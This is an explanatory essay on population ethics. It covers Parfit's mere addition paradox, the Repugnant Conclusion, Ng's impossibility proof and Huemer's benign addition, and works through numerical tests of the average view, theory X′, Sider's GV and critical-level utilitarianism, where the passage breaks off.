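# The Mere Addition Paradox and the Impossibility Theorems of Population Ethics

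## What it means to rank populations by welfare

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, and which people. Most ethical theory takes the people as given and asks how they should fare, but a couple deciding whether to have another child cannot take them as given, and neither can a government setting its policy on births. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) adds the less obvious case of a warming climate that reduces the number of people the planet can support. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the field most of its central problems, including the mere addition paradox, in which a few plausible judgments about adding people to the world contradict one another. Later writers, above all Gustaf Arrhenius in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), proved impossibility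 theorems, which show that no ranking of populations by welfare can meet all of a short list of conditions that look hard to deny.

### Lifetime welfare and the neutral level

Welfare is how well a person's life as a whole goes for that person. So someone who has one terrible year and seventy good ones does not have negative welfare, and a miserable composer has low welfare even if their symphonies delight millions.

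Some lives are bad enough to be worse than nothing for the people who live them, so the scale needs a dividing line. Arrhenius draws it at a life with no good or bad components. A life with the same welfare as that one has neutral welfare, a life above it has positive welfare (it is "worth living"), and a life below it has negative welfare. A life barely worth living is just above the line. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) uses a slightly different test, in which a life is neutral if it is exactly as good for the person living it as a neutral component, one that makes a life neither better nor worse.

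Neither definition specifies what the good and bad components are. Hedonists say they are pleasure and pain. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and objective-list theorists hold that some goods, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit people whether they want them or not. These theories can set the threshold for a life worth living differently. A hedonist would count a life consisting of a few happy days as worth living, while an objective-list theorist might put it below the threshold. Arrhenius doubts that the problems of population ethics depend on such differences, as long as the theory of welfare roughly matches common judgments about which lives are good.

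That proviso excludes the view proposed by the philosopher Christoph Fehige, on which frustrated preferences count against a life and satisfied ones add nothing, so no life ever rises above neutral. Claims about populations with very high welfare would then apply to no one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out, this theory implies that a one-year life with every preference satisfied has the same welfare as a completely fulfilled life of a hundred years, which is hard to accept just to avoid a puzzle.

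### Better populations and right acts

In this literature, a population is a finite set of lives. It may include everyone who ever lives, only the next generation, or only the people whose lives some policy would affect. A population axiology ranks populations of any size by how good they are. A welfarist axiology ranks them only by the welfare of the people in them, so liberty, desert and natural beauty can affect the ranking only by changing how well somebody's life goes.

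Most people think that welfare is not the only thing that matters. Arrhenius (2013) argues in *Repugnant Conclusion* that they still need to consider how to rank populations by welfare. The examples can be constructed so that rights, promises and other values do not favour either population. Anyone who grants that welfare matters when other things are equal must then say which population is better.

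"Better" here applies to outcomes. In Parfit's example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not happened, although no one did wrong by causing it. A ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. Someone can believe that the world would be better with one more happy child in it and also believe that no couple has a duty to have one. Hilary Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that many moral theories limit the pursuit of good outcomes, either by forbidding certain acts outright or by allowing people to give special weight to their own lives. She adds that a plausible theory must still give the goodness of outcomes some role. Nearly every ethical theory therefore needs an axiology, a ranking of outcomes by how good they are, as one of its parts.

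One reason to rank whole populations is that asking what is better for each person may not always settle which outcome is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases adapted from Parfit. A pregnant woman has an illness that will leave her child with a permanent disability unless she takes a simple treatment. Another woman, not yet pregnant, has an illness that will have the same effect on any child she conceives now, but her illness will pass in a few months. The first woman should take the treatment because her child will be better off. If the second woman waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the child she would have had now gains nothing from the delay. Most people still think it better that she wait. If they are right, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone.

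### Transitive and complete rankings

The basic relation in an axiology is "at least as good as". If A is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, then A is better than B. If the relation holds in both directions, A and B are equally good.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a first and a second item and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. Suppose that ten people at welfare 90 are better than ten people at welfare 80, and that ten people at welfare 80 are better than ten people at welfare 70. If "better than" is transitive, the ten people at 90 are better than the ten at 70. This example is uncontroversial, but such inferences are disputed when the chain is long and the populations in it differ in size.

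A ranking is complete if, of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, quotes an example from Parfit, about individual lives, in which completeness seems to fail. A person's life as a writer might not be better than the same person's life as a doctor, and the life as a doctor might not be better than a life as a slightly less successful writer. Yet the more successful writer's life is clearly better than the less successful writer's. If the doctor's life were at least as good as the more successful writer's, it would also be better than the less successful writer's, which it is not. So the doctor's life is neither better than the more successful writer's nor equally good. Since the more successful writer's life is not better than the doctor's either, the two are incomparable.

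Philosophers dispute whether populations can be incomparable in this way. In his 2000 paper, Arrhenius made completeness part of the definition of a welfarist axiology. By 2011, he required only that the ranking be transitive and that every population be at least as good as itself.

### The total and average views

Take a population X of *n* people, with welfare w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. The two simplest axiologies give it these values:

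Total view: V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average view: V(X) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / *n*

On each view, one population is better than another if and only if its value is higher. Since the total is the average multiplied by *n*, the views always give the same ranking of two populations of the same size, but they can give opposite rankings when the sizes differ.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
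|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |

The second population is better on the total view, since it has twice the total welfare of the first, but it is much worse on the average view.

Greaves observes that the total view is well defined only once the welfare scale has a zero point, which philosophers normally put at the neutral level. The average view does not need one. If the neutral level is really at 0.6 on the table's scale instead of 0, everyone's welfare is 0.6 lower than listed. The first population's total becomes 994 and the second's becomes 800, so the total view now favours the first. The averages also fall by 0.6, but their order stays the same. A small mistake about the neutral level can therefore reverse the total view's verdict when people's lives are barely worth living.

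Parfit states the total and average principles so that they cover everyone who ever lives. If the average principle counted only people still alive after a choice, killing everyone except the most ecstatic would raise the average and so count as an improvement. Well before Parfit, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that, on utilitarian principles, population should grow until total happiness is greatest, which need not be when average happiness is greatest.

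### Why policy runs into the question

Governments mostly treat a change in population size as neither good nor bad in itself. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) suggest that many people share what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality: adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. They then show that this intuition has an implausible consequence. Suppose one climate policy would add a group of people with very low positive welfare to the present population, and another would add an equally large group with very high welfare. If each addition is neutral, and the ranking is complete, then each enlarged population is exactly as good as the present one. By transitivity, the two enlarged populations are equally good, but surely it is better to add the people with excellent lives.

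How much the choice of ranking matters is partly an empirical question. *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) examined it using DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The paper calculated the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide, expressed in present-day dollars. Replacing the United Nations' low population projection with its high one raised that cost for 2025 by 85% on the total view and 5% on the average view. The increases differ because the total view multiplies the average wellbeing of each period by the number of people alive in it, so climate damage counts for more when it falls on more people. On the average view, extra people matter in the model only through the effect of their emissions on average wellbeing.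 (The "average" here is a sum of discounted averages, one for each period, rather than the single average over all lives in the formula above.) Whether slower population growth would make things better overall, and not just make climate policy cheaper, also depended on which view the model used.

Broome and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have both worried that climate policy must remain in doubt until someone settles population ethics. Arrhenius and colleagues think this may be too pessimistic, since every axiology might recommend the same response to climate change given the actual facts. Two of the three also worked on the carbon study, and the two papers do not really conflict, because a population forecast raises the carbon price under both views, by 85% under one and 5% under the other.

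### The Repugnant Conclusion

Writers on this subject draw populations as blocks. The width of a block is the number of people and its height is the welfare of each of them, so its area is their total welfare. Where everyone is equally well off, the height is also the average. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004) begins with a block A and a block B that is twice as wide and somewhat more than half as tall. B is better on the total view because its area is larger, while A is better on the average view because it is taller.

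Blocks for large populations are hard to draw to scale. If the block for the ten people in the table were one centimetre wide and ten centimetres tall, the block for the 2,000 would be two metres wide and one millimetre tall. Published diagrams often use dashes to show that a block should be far wider than drawn.

Parfit continues the series through C and onward to Z, an enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living. On the total view, Z can be the best population in the series. If *n* people each have welfare *w*, and a life barely worth living has welfare *e*, then more than *nw*/*e* such lives have a larger total. For example, more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 have a larger total than ten billion lives at welfare 100. This assumes that welfare behaves like ordinary numbers, so that a small positive amount, added enough times, exceeds any finite sum.

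Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion. According to it, however well off a population of ten billion or more people may be, some far bigger population would be better, other things being equal, although everyone in the bigger one has a life barely worth living. Arrhenius and later writers drop the ten-billion minimum and state the claim for a population of any size with very high welfare.

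The lives in Z might be barely worth living for different reasons. They might contain great ecstasies that just outweigh great agonies. Parfit asks his readers to picture duller lives, with no suffering and very little good, nothing but "muzak and potatoes". Arrhenius and colleagues mention a third possibility, that the people in Z simply live much shorter lives than the people in A, perhaps 40 years instead of 80. A reader who finds one of these possibilities repugnant may not mind another.

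Parfit considers the choice between A and Z only technically impossible, because it requires some further assumptions about resources but no change in the laws of nature. This is his reply to the possible objection that nobody will ever face the choice, since no stock of resources would produce Z's enormous total. He contrasts Z with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being who gets so much more happiness from resources than other people do that total happiness would be greatest if everyone else went without. Parfit argues that no one can picture such a being's life, which would have to be millions of times better than any human life. A life barely worth living is easy to picture, and Z is only a great many such lives. Some defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion reply that people fail to picture how many lives that is.

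Parfit found the conclusion very hard to accept and saw it as a strong reason to resist the total view. The average view avoids the conclusion but has other implications that look at least as bad. Parfit also did not think that giving up the total view was enough to avoid it. Someone who has never believed in adding up welfare can still be led from A towards Z by judgments about people whose lives are well worth living and whose existence harms no one.

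## Parfit's argument from adding people

Parfit builds the argument, in chapter 19 of *Reasons and Persons*, from three populations. Everyone in A has a very high quality of life. A+ contains a group exactly like A and also an equally large group of people who are worse off, though their lives are worth living. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at about four-fifths of the level in A. These figures fit the description:

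| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | 20 people at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

Parfit had already published the paradox in an article, *Future generations* (1982). The book repeats it and adds stronger versions.

To rule out injustice, Parfit puts the two groups of A+ on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that neither knows the other exists. In A, the Americas are empty. He calls the step from A to A+ "mere addition". The extra people have lives worth living, they affect no one else, and their existence involves no social injustice.

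### Why A+ does not seem worse than A

Parfit asks whether A+ is worse than A, that is, whether it would have been better if the people in the Americas had never lived. He thinks most people could not honestly answer yes. He does not ask whether A+ is better than A, which many people would deny because they see nothing good in the existence of extra people as such.

Some readers may feel they have no view on such a question. For them, Parfit adds a case called A+ Hell in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. In this case the extra people are innocent, have lives much worse than nothing, and would kill themselves if their torturers let them. Everyone agrees that A+ Hell is worse than A, so people can compare populations of different sizes. But A+ has none of the features that make A+ Hell worse than A.

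A+ has a lower average than A. But if lowering the average by mere addition made things worse, then whether to have a child today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because the happier they were, the more likely a new child is to lower the average of all lives ever lived. Parfit remarks that Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision. He also imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, with only enough antidote for the French, who are the best-off people in the world. Every other nation dies out, and the French end up slightly worse off than they would have been. The average level of future lives is still higher, because the billions of people who never exist would have been less well off than the French, but it is hard to see this outcome as an improvement.

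The more serious objection is that A+ contains inequality. Parfit accepts that this is a bad feature. It would disappear if the extra people were as well off as everyone else, or if they had never existed, but he thinks only the first change would be an improvement. Similarly, he argues that if some extra people have good lives that contain some pain, it would be better if they had less pain, but not if they had never existed. Parfit grants that some people think the inequality is enough to make A+ worse than A, and they avoid the paradox by rejecting this step.

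### Why B seems better than A+

Parfit compares A+ with B through an intermediate case, Divided B, in which B's population still lives on both sides of an ocean nobody has crossed. A+ and Divided B contain the same number of people, so ordinary moral principles apply to them. If natural changes in the environment slowly turned A+ into Divided B, each of the better-off people in the example would lose 20 units of welfare and each of the worse-off would gain 30. The total would rise and the inequality would disappear, so Divided B is better than A+. When somebody then crosses the Atlantic, Divided B becomes B without any change in anyone's welfare, so B is also better than A+.

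Someone might object that equality matters only between people in the same society. Parfit answers with two people, Rich and Poor, whose societies cannot communicate. A third person can either prevent Rich from falling to a lower level or raise Poor to that level, and Poor would gain more than Rich would lose. Most people would think it better to help Poor, partly because he is worse off. Total well-being is also higher in B, so the comparison does not depend on equality alone.

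Anyone who denies that B is better than A+ must hold that a loss to the best-off people matters more than a larger gain to an equal number of people who are worse off through no fault of their own. Parfit calls this the Elitist View. He points out that those who accept it must also apply it to the actual world, where few people would find it tolerable.

### Three judgments that contradict one another

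Most people, Parfit thinks, also believe that B is worse than A, since B is twice as many people who are all worse off. That makes three judgments:

- A+ is not worse than A.
- B is better than A+.
- B is worse than A.

Suppose that B is worse than A. Since B is better than A+, the transitivity of "better than" implies that A+ is also worse than A, which contradicts the first judgment. The derivation uses no sums or averages and does not assume that every pair of populations is comparable. Parfit compares it to height: if Ann is no taller than Bob, then nobody shorter than Ann can be taller than Bob.

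Each of the three judgments is a verdict that takes everything into account, so at least one of them must be false. This differs from an ordinary clash of values. A person can consistently care about both equality and total welfare, though they will sometimes have to decide which matters more in a given case.

If A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ is worse than A. But this inference alone is not enough reason to reject the judgment that A+ is not worse than A, because one could use any two of the three judgments to reject the third in the same way. Anyone who rejects the judgment that A+ is not worse than A has to find A+ worse when comparing it with A alone.

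Another complaint is that the argument is a trick. Adding the extra people seems harmless at first, but by the time the population has become B, each member of the original group has lost 20. Parfit answers by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century and never turned into B. Nobody loses anything in this version, but it still seems no better for the worse-off half never to have lived, and a change to B still seems as if it would have been an improvement. He also considers the suggestion that A+ is worse than A only if it could have changed into B. That might be plausible as a claim about what people ought to do, since whether an act is right can depend on the alternatives, but it is less plausible as a claim about which of two outcomes is better when nobody is choosing between them and the change never happens.

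Frances Kamm and J. L. Mackie suggested separately that there could be an egalitarian duty to turn A+ into B even though the change would not be an improvement. Parfit thought this might solve part of the paradox but not all of it.

### From B towards Z

C has twice as many people as B, each with four-fifths of the welfare, just as B does compared with A. Each round first doubles the population by adding people at half the current welfare level, then moves everyone to four-fifths of the level before the addition.

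| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 (B) | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 320 | 32.8 | 10,486 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.7 | 109,951 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 1.15 | 12,089,258 |

After twenty rounds, the population resembles Z, with about 10.5 million people at a welfare of about 1.15. Someone who believes that mere addition makes things better must accept that each population in the table is better than the one before it, and therefore that the last is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

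Parfit claimed only that A+ is not worse than A. If so, B is not worse than A, C is not worse than B, and so on. But "not worse than" need not be transitive. In Parfit's example, a writer's life is not worse than a doctor's, and the doctor's is not worse than a more successful writer's, but the first writer's life is worse than the second's. Populations may behave in the same way, so C could be worse than A. If the extra people in A+ had a welfare of 60 instead of 50, the result would be better than A+, yet both versions might be neither better nor worse than A. Parfit credits the point to Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen, and says that he and many others had overlooked it for more than ten years.

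So a person can accept every step of the chain and still believe that 10.5 million people at 1.15 are far worse than ten people at 100. This is impossible in a complete ranking, where "not worse than" means "at least as good as", which is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore infers that B is better than A only "given full comparability among populations".

Anyone who avoids the paradox this way gives up the judgment that B is worse than A and has to treat A and B as incomparable. Parfit was willing to consider this, and in later work he put much more emphasis on the imprecision of such comparisons.

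### Ng's three conditions

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, found an argument that reaches Z in a single round. It rests on two principles, which Arrhenius states as follows, in slightly different words:

- **Mere Addition Principle:** adding any number of people with positive welfare, without affecting the welfare of the original people, does not make a population worse.
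- **Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle:** a population with perfect equality is better than an unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare.

Ng states the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle only for cases where the same individuals exist in both populations, but Arrhenius observes that Ng's discussion also covers populations made up of different people. No complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both principles and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

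To prove it, let A consist of *n* people at a very high level *u*. Let *e* be the welfare of a life barely worth living, and let *d* be lower than *e* but still positive. To make A+, add *m* people at level *d*, choosing *m* large enough to pull the average below *e*:

(*nu* + *md*) / (*n* + *m*) < *e*, which holds whenever *m* > *n*(*u* − *e*) / (*e* − *d*)

Z has *n* + *m* people, all at level *e*. For ten people at 100, with *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, *m* must exceed 1,980 for Z to have a higher average than A+. Adding 2,000 people gives A+ an average of about 0.995, while Z has 2,010 people at level 1.

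1. By the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is not worse than A.
2. By the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, Z is better than A+, because Z is the same size, perfectly equal, and higher on average.
3. Z is not worse than A. If A were better than Z, then A would be better than A+ by transitivity, contrary to step 1.
4. **Completeness comes in here.** If the ranking is complete, then A+, being not worse than A, is at least as good as A. Since Z is better than A+, it follows by transitivity that Z is better than A.

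A could be any population of equally well-off people with very high welfare, so step 4 is the Repugnant Conclusion.

Without completeness the proof stops at step 3. Ng was aware of the gap. *No Theory X in Shining Armour*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his version, in which a billion people have a billion units of welfare each and a billion trillion more have one unit each. Sharing a slightly larger total equally gives everyone 1.01 units. Ng wrote that this last population is "better than or at least not worse than" the original billion, and he counted even the weaker claim as an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, although the usual definition requires Z to be better. But most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion do so because they think Z is worse than A, and step 3 already contradicts that. Giving up completeness therefore helps much less against this proof, which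 has only one round, than against Parfit's chain, where incomparability could build up over twenty rounds until the last population was worse than the first.

Arrhenius describes Ng's result as similar to Parfit's paradox but not the same. Parfit's third judgment is that B is worse than A. A reader may well not share it, since B is only twice the size of A and its people are not much worse off. Parfit came to think that the judgment depends on the details. If the best things in life were even better in B than in A, and people in B were worse off only because they had these things much less often, he would no longer believe that B was worse. Ng's result relies instead on the view about Z, which is much more widely shared.

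Ng took his proof to show that "Theory X does not exist". Theory X was Parfit's name for the theory of beneficence he had sought but not found, which would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the other problems in his book. Ng gave up one of the three conditions, that of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

Few people have wanted to give up the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Parfit suggested to Arrhenius that it might not be convincing where the good things in life are of much poorer quality in the equal population. Arrhenius replies that one can assume they are of the same quality in both populations and are shared equally in the equal one. Many writers have instead proposed dropping the Mere Addition Principle.

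### Letting the original people gain

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, changes the addition so that it also benefits the people who were there already. He calls this benign addition, and uses it as part of a case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. His populations are:

| Population | Members | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 2 |
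| Z | the 100 million people of A+, all at 3 | 3 |

According to his Benign Addition Principle, a world becomes better if everyone in it gains something and new people with worthwhile lives join them, so A+ is better than A. Z is better than A+ by the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, so Z is better than A by transitivity.

Every comparison is now "better than" rather than "not worse than", so incomparability can no longer block the inference. The proof does not assume completeness, but it does assume that "better than" is transitive, which a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have denied.

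The change also answers people who doubt that the welfare of merely possible people should count. On their view, only the original million matter when comparing A with A+, because only they exist in both. In an ordinary mere addition these people neither gain nor lose, so the view gives no reason to call A+ better, but in Huemer's version they each gain a point. Huemer argues that if the other 99 million count as well, A+ is better for them too, since they would rather live at level 1 than not live at all. He generalises this into the Modal Pareto Principle: if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer one of them out of self-interest, that world is better.

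Parfit had used the same device earlier, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He starts with an A+ that contains two very well-off groups. In a population called Alpha, both groups rise to level 105, and a vast number of further groups exist on distant planets at level 45. It is hard to deny that Alpha is better than A+, because that would mean it would not have been worse if the people at level 45 had never existed and everyone else had been less well off. Next, the best-off group in Alpha loses a little so that an equally large group can gain much more, and so on through a long series of populations, until everyone has a life barely worth living. Parfit notes that each step in this argument is a change for the better, unlike in the familiar argument about a heap of sand, where removing one grain supposedly makes no difference.

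In another version, from *Reasons and Persons*, the groups live one after another. In one history, humanity lives extremely well for two thousand years, until the Sun destroys it. In the other, people live even better during those two thousand years and dig deep caves, where their descendants survive for many thousands of years more in lives that are much poorer but still worth living. Parfit argues that anyone who prefers the shorter history must think it better that the people in the caves never live, even though everyone who does live is worse off in that history. He calls this belief absurd. The earlier objection about inequality is also weaker in this version, because there is no inequality between people living at the same time.

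The same change repairs the chain of twenty rounds. Each addition now also raises the existing people's welfare by one per cent. In the first round, ten people go from 100 to 101 while ten more join them at 50. The average of this new A+ is 75.5, so B, with everyone at 80, is still better than it by the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. B is now better than A, whereas before it was only not worse. The proportions are the same in every round, so each round ends with a better population than it began with, and 10.5 million people at 1.15 are better than ten people at 100.

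### Additions barely worth living

Huemer's version is still open to a doubt Parfit had about the added lives. It is easy to accept adding people at 50 to a population at 100, but the added people have very low positive welfare in Ng's version and are at 1 in Huemer's. In a referee's report that Arrhenius quotes, Parfit wrote that most people have little trouble judging A+ worse than A when the added lives are barely above the neutral level. In correspondence he rejected the Mere Addition Principle for such cases, and he also had doubts about it where the added people are much worse off than everyone else.

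The idea is already in *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit takes it from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Kavka called a life restricted if it is seriously deficient in one or more of the things that generally make human life valuable. He held that it is undesirable in itself for people to live restricted lives, even if those lives are worth living on the whole. Parfit thought this far too broad, because some people who are blind or cannot have children have lives well worth living, and it is not bad that they exist. But he found the view more plausible for lives that lack nearly everything that makes life good. He used the term "Bad Level" for the level of welfare at or below which it is bad in itself that a life is lived, and suggested that it may be somewhat higher than the point where life stops being worth living.

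If there is such a level, and the extra people in A+ fall below it, Huemer's additional point of welfare for the original million may not outweigh the addition of 99 million lives that it would have been better for no one to live. Parfit's suggestion allows that a life can be worth living for the person who lives it and still make the world worse. It is therefore compatible with the reply a defender of Huemer could make, that those 99 million people are glad to be alive.

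Parfit did not think this achieved much, because the additions do not have to go below the Bad Level. Suppose the Bad Level is 5 on the scale of the worked example. The chain, with its one per cent gains, can still run for eleven rounds before the next addition would fall below 5, by which point it has reached 20,480 people at about 8.6. If each added group is only slightly worse off than the rest, the chain can go lower still, to lives just above 5. Parfit called the result of his own version of this argument the New Repugnant Conclusion. He found it very repugnant too, since lives only a little above the Bad Level are still "crimped and mean". A higher Bad Level would make that end point easier to accept, but it would also imply that, for the good of the world, more people with lives worth living should never have existed.

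## Proposed rankings and the cases that count against them

Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion still needs a way to rank populations, and philosophers and economists have proposed several formulas. The usual way to test a formula is to calculate the values of two populations and ask whether anyone could believe the resulting order. Each ranking discussed here was meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or does avoid it, and each fails this test for at least one pair of populations.

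### The average view

On the average view, people at welfare 1 can never be better than ten people at 100, however many of them there are, because their average is still 1. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, suspects that economists like the view for another reason: they want to make people better off and have no interest in having more people. But an average can rise because existing people gain or because new people arrive who are better off than the rest, and the view counts both as improvements. Broome therefore sees it as a failed attempt to treat creating people as neutral.

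The average view gives no weight to the number of people, even when hardly anyone exists. In an example of Parfit's, Adam and Eve will each have a welfare level of 100 whatever they do, and they can create a hundred people at level 99. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, points out that creating these people would lower the average to about 99, so the average view ranks the world with a hundred more excellent lives as worse.

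The results are harder to accept when the average is negative. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, take two people at 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average to about −3.3. On the average view this is an improvement, although the third person's life is worse than nothing and benefits no one else. By the same reasoning, a population of millions in slightly milder torment is better than a population of one person in constant torture. In Parfit's version, which Arrhenius quotes, the average view implies that the victims of sadistic tyrants ought to have children if the tyrants truthfully promise that the children will suffer slightly less than their parents.

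The average view also has implausible implications when existing people are happy. Suppose ten people live at 100. Adding one person at −10 gives an average of 90, while adding ten people at 50 gives an average of 75, so the average view implies that it is better to add the person with negative welfare. Arrhenius gave the name "Sadistic Conclusion" to the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Blackorby and colleagues use the name for a different claim, that any population of people with negative welfare is better than some larger population of people with positive welfare. The average view does not imply their version, because a positive average is always higher than a negative one.

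### Ng's theory X′

In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested a compromise in which an extra life matters a great deal when there are few people and very little when there are many. He compared humanity to an endangered species, which we try hard to save because so few members remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Noah, who would have had a much stronger duty to have children after the Flood than anyone has today.

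Ng, who accepted the Repugnant Conclusion himself, gave the compromise a precise form and called it theory X′:

V(X) = *f*(*n*) × average welfare, where *f*(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ and *k* is between 0 and 1

If *k* were 1, *f*(*n*) would equal *n* and the formula would be the total view. For any smaller *k*, each additional person adds less to *f*(*n*) than the one before, and *f*(*n*) never reaches 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.9, that limit is 10. Ten people at welfare 100 then have a value of about 651, while any number of people at welfare 1 have a value below 10, so Z is always worse than A.

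Arrhenius tests the theory, with *k* = 0.9, on a world containing one person at 100:

| Population | *f*(*n*) | Average welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| The same person and two more at +1 | 2.71 | 34 | 92.14 |
| The same person and one more at −1 | 1.9 | 49.5 | 94.05 |

Adding the two people with lives worth living makes the world worse, contrary to the Mere Addition Principle. It is even worse than adding one person with negative welfare, so theory X′ implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

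Ng granted that theory X′ violates the Mere Addition Principle, but he thought it did so only in the less compelling cases. If *k* is close to one, the principle still holds when the new people are not much worse off than the others and the existing population is not very large. A higher *k* resolves Arrhenius's example. At *k* = 0.99, adding the two people at +1 gives a value of about 101, and adding the person at −1 gives 98.5.

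The problem returns in larger populations. With *k* still at 0.99, a population of 1,000 people at 100 has a value of almost 10,000. Adding another 1,000 people at 90 would reduce it to 9,500, while adding one person at −100 would reduce it only to about 9,980. So on this view it is better to add one dreadful life than a thousand excellent ones. Arrhenius argues that such cases exist for every choice of *k*.

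He also notes that raising *k* makes theory X′ behave more like the total view. At *k* = 0.999, ten people at welfare 100 have a value of about 996, and about 5,400 people at welfare 1 are better. No number of people at welfare 1 is better than eleven people at welfare 100, because the eleven have a value of about 1,095 and the total value of lives at welfare 1 never reaches 1,000. The theory still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but few people who find that conclusion repugnant would accept a ranking that avoids it for eleven people and not for ten. Adjusting *k* changes where the bad cases occur without eliminating them.

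Like the average view, theory X′ can imply that adding miserable people makes a large population better. At *k* = 0.9, a hundred people at −100 have a value of about −1,000. Adding a hundred people at −50 raises the value to about −750.

An obvious repair is to reduce the value of extra good lives only and count every bad life in full. Suppose that *n* people at 100 contribute 100 × *f*(*n*), with *k* = 0.9, and that each person at −10 contributes −10. A planet with ten people at 100 and one at −10 then scores 641. But the good lives can never contribute more than 1,000 in total, while the bad lives can subtract any amount. A universe of 101 such planets scores −10. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, call this sort of result "Another Absurd Conclusion", after a related one of Parfit's. If a mixture of lives makes one planet good, adding more planets like it should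 not make the universe bad.

### Sider's GV

James Hudson had argued that every compromise between the total and average views would fall to the same objections about mere addition as the average view. Sider constructed a counterexample to that claim. His ranking, GV (for "geometric value"), reduces the weight of individual people according to their place in an order:

GV(X) = (u₁ + *k*u₂ + *k*²u₃ + …) + (v₁ + *k*v₂ + *k*²v₃ + …)

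The u's are the welfare levels of everyone at or above neutral, with the highest first. The v's are the negative levels, with the lowest first. Again *k* is between 0 and 1. (Sider divides by powers of a number *r* greater than one, which is equivalent.) If everyone has welfare *e*, the value can never exceed *e*/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.5, a population at welfare 1 scores less than 2 however large it is, while a single person at 100 scores 100.

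GV also satisfies the Mere Addition Principle. With *k* = 0.5, two people at 10 and 4 score 10 + 2 = 12. If someone at 6 joins them, the person at 4 drops to third place and the score becomes 10 + 3 + 1 = 14. Adding someone with positive welfare always raises the score. Anyone ranked below the newcomer counts for less, but each existing place is filled by someone at least as well off as before, and there is one more place at the end.

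The cost is a bias towards the people who are already best off. Take two populations of two people, still with *k* = 0.5:

- (10, 10) scores 10 + 5 = 15.
- (13, 6) scores 13 + 3 = 16.

The unequal pair has less total welfare yet is better according to GV, which violates the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Arrhenius shows that the same can happen to any equal population of two or more people with positive welfare. Starting from equality, a gain to one person outweighs a larger loss to another if the gain is more than *k* times the loss.

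Sider thought that the most plausible versions would have *k* close to one. The bias is then slight in a population of two, but with *k* = 0.99 the person in last place in a population of 500 has a weight of about 0.007. If all 500 people start at 100, raising one of them to 101 while lowering another to 1 is an improvement on this ranking.

Another case, which Arrhenius credits to Krister Bykvist, concerns a world full of people in agony. Suppose there are ten of them, all at −100, and *k* = 0.5. Adding an eleventh person at −100 lowers the score by only about 0.1, because ten others come first in the order of misery. Adding a person at +1 raises the score by a full point, because that person would be the only happy one. GV therefore ranks creating both people as better than creating neither.

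Sider did not advocate GV. He disliked its implications for distribution, and he saw that it still faced an objection involving the ancient Egyptians. If someone creates two hermits today, the welfare of Egyptians who died thousands of years ago affects how much each hermit's life counts relative to the other's.

### Critical-level utilitarianism

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984 that a life should make the world better only if its welfare is above some fixed critical level *c*:

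V(X) = (w₁ − *c*) + (w₂ − *c*) + … + (wₙ − *c*)

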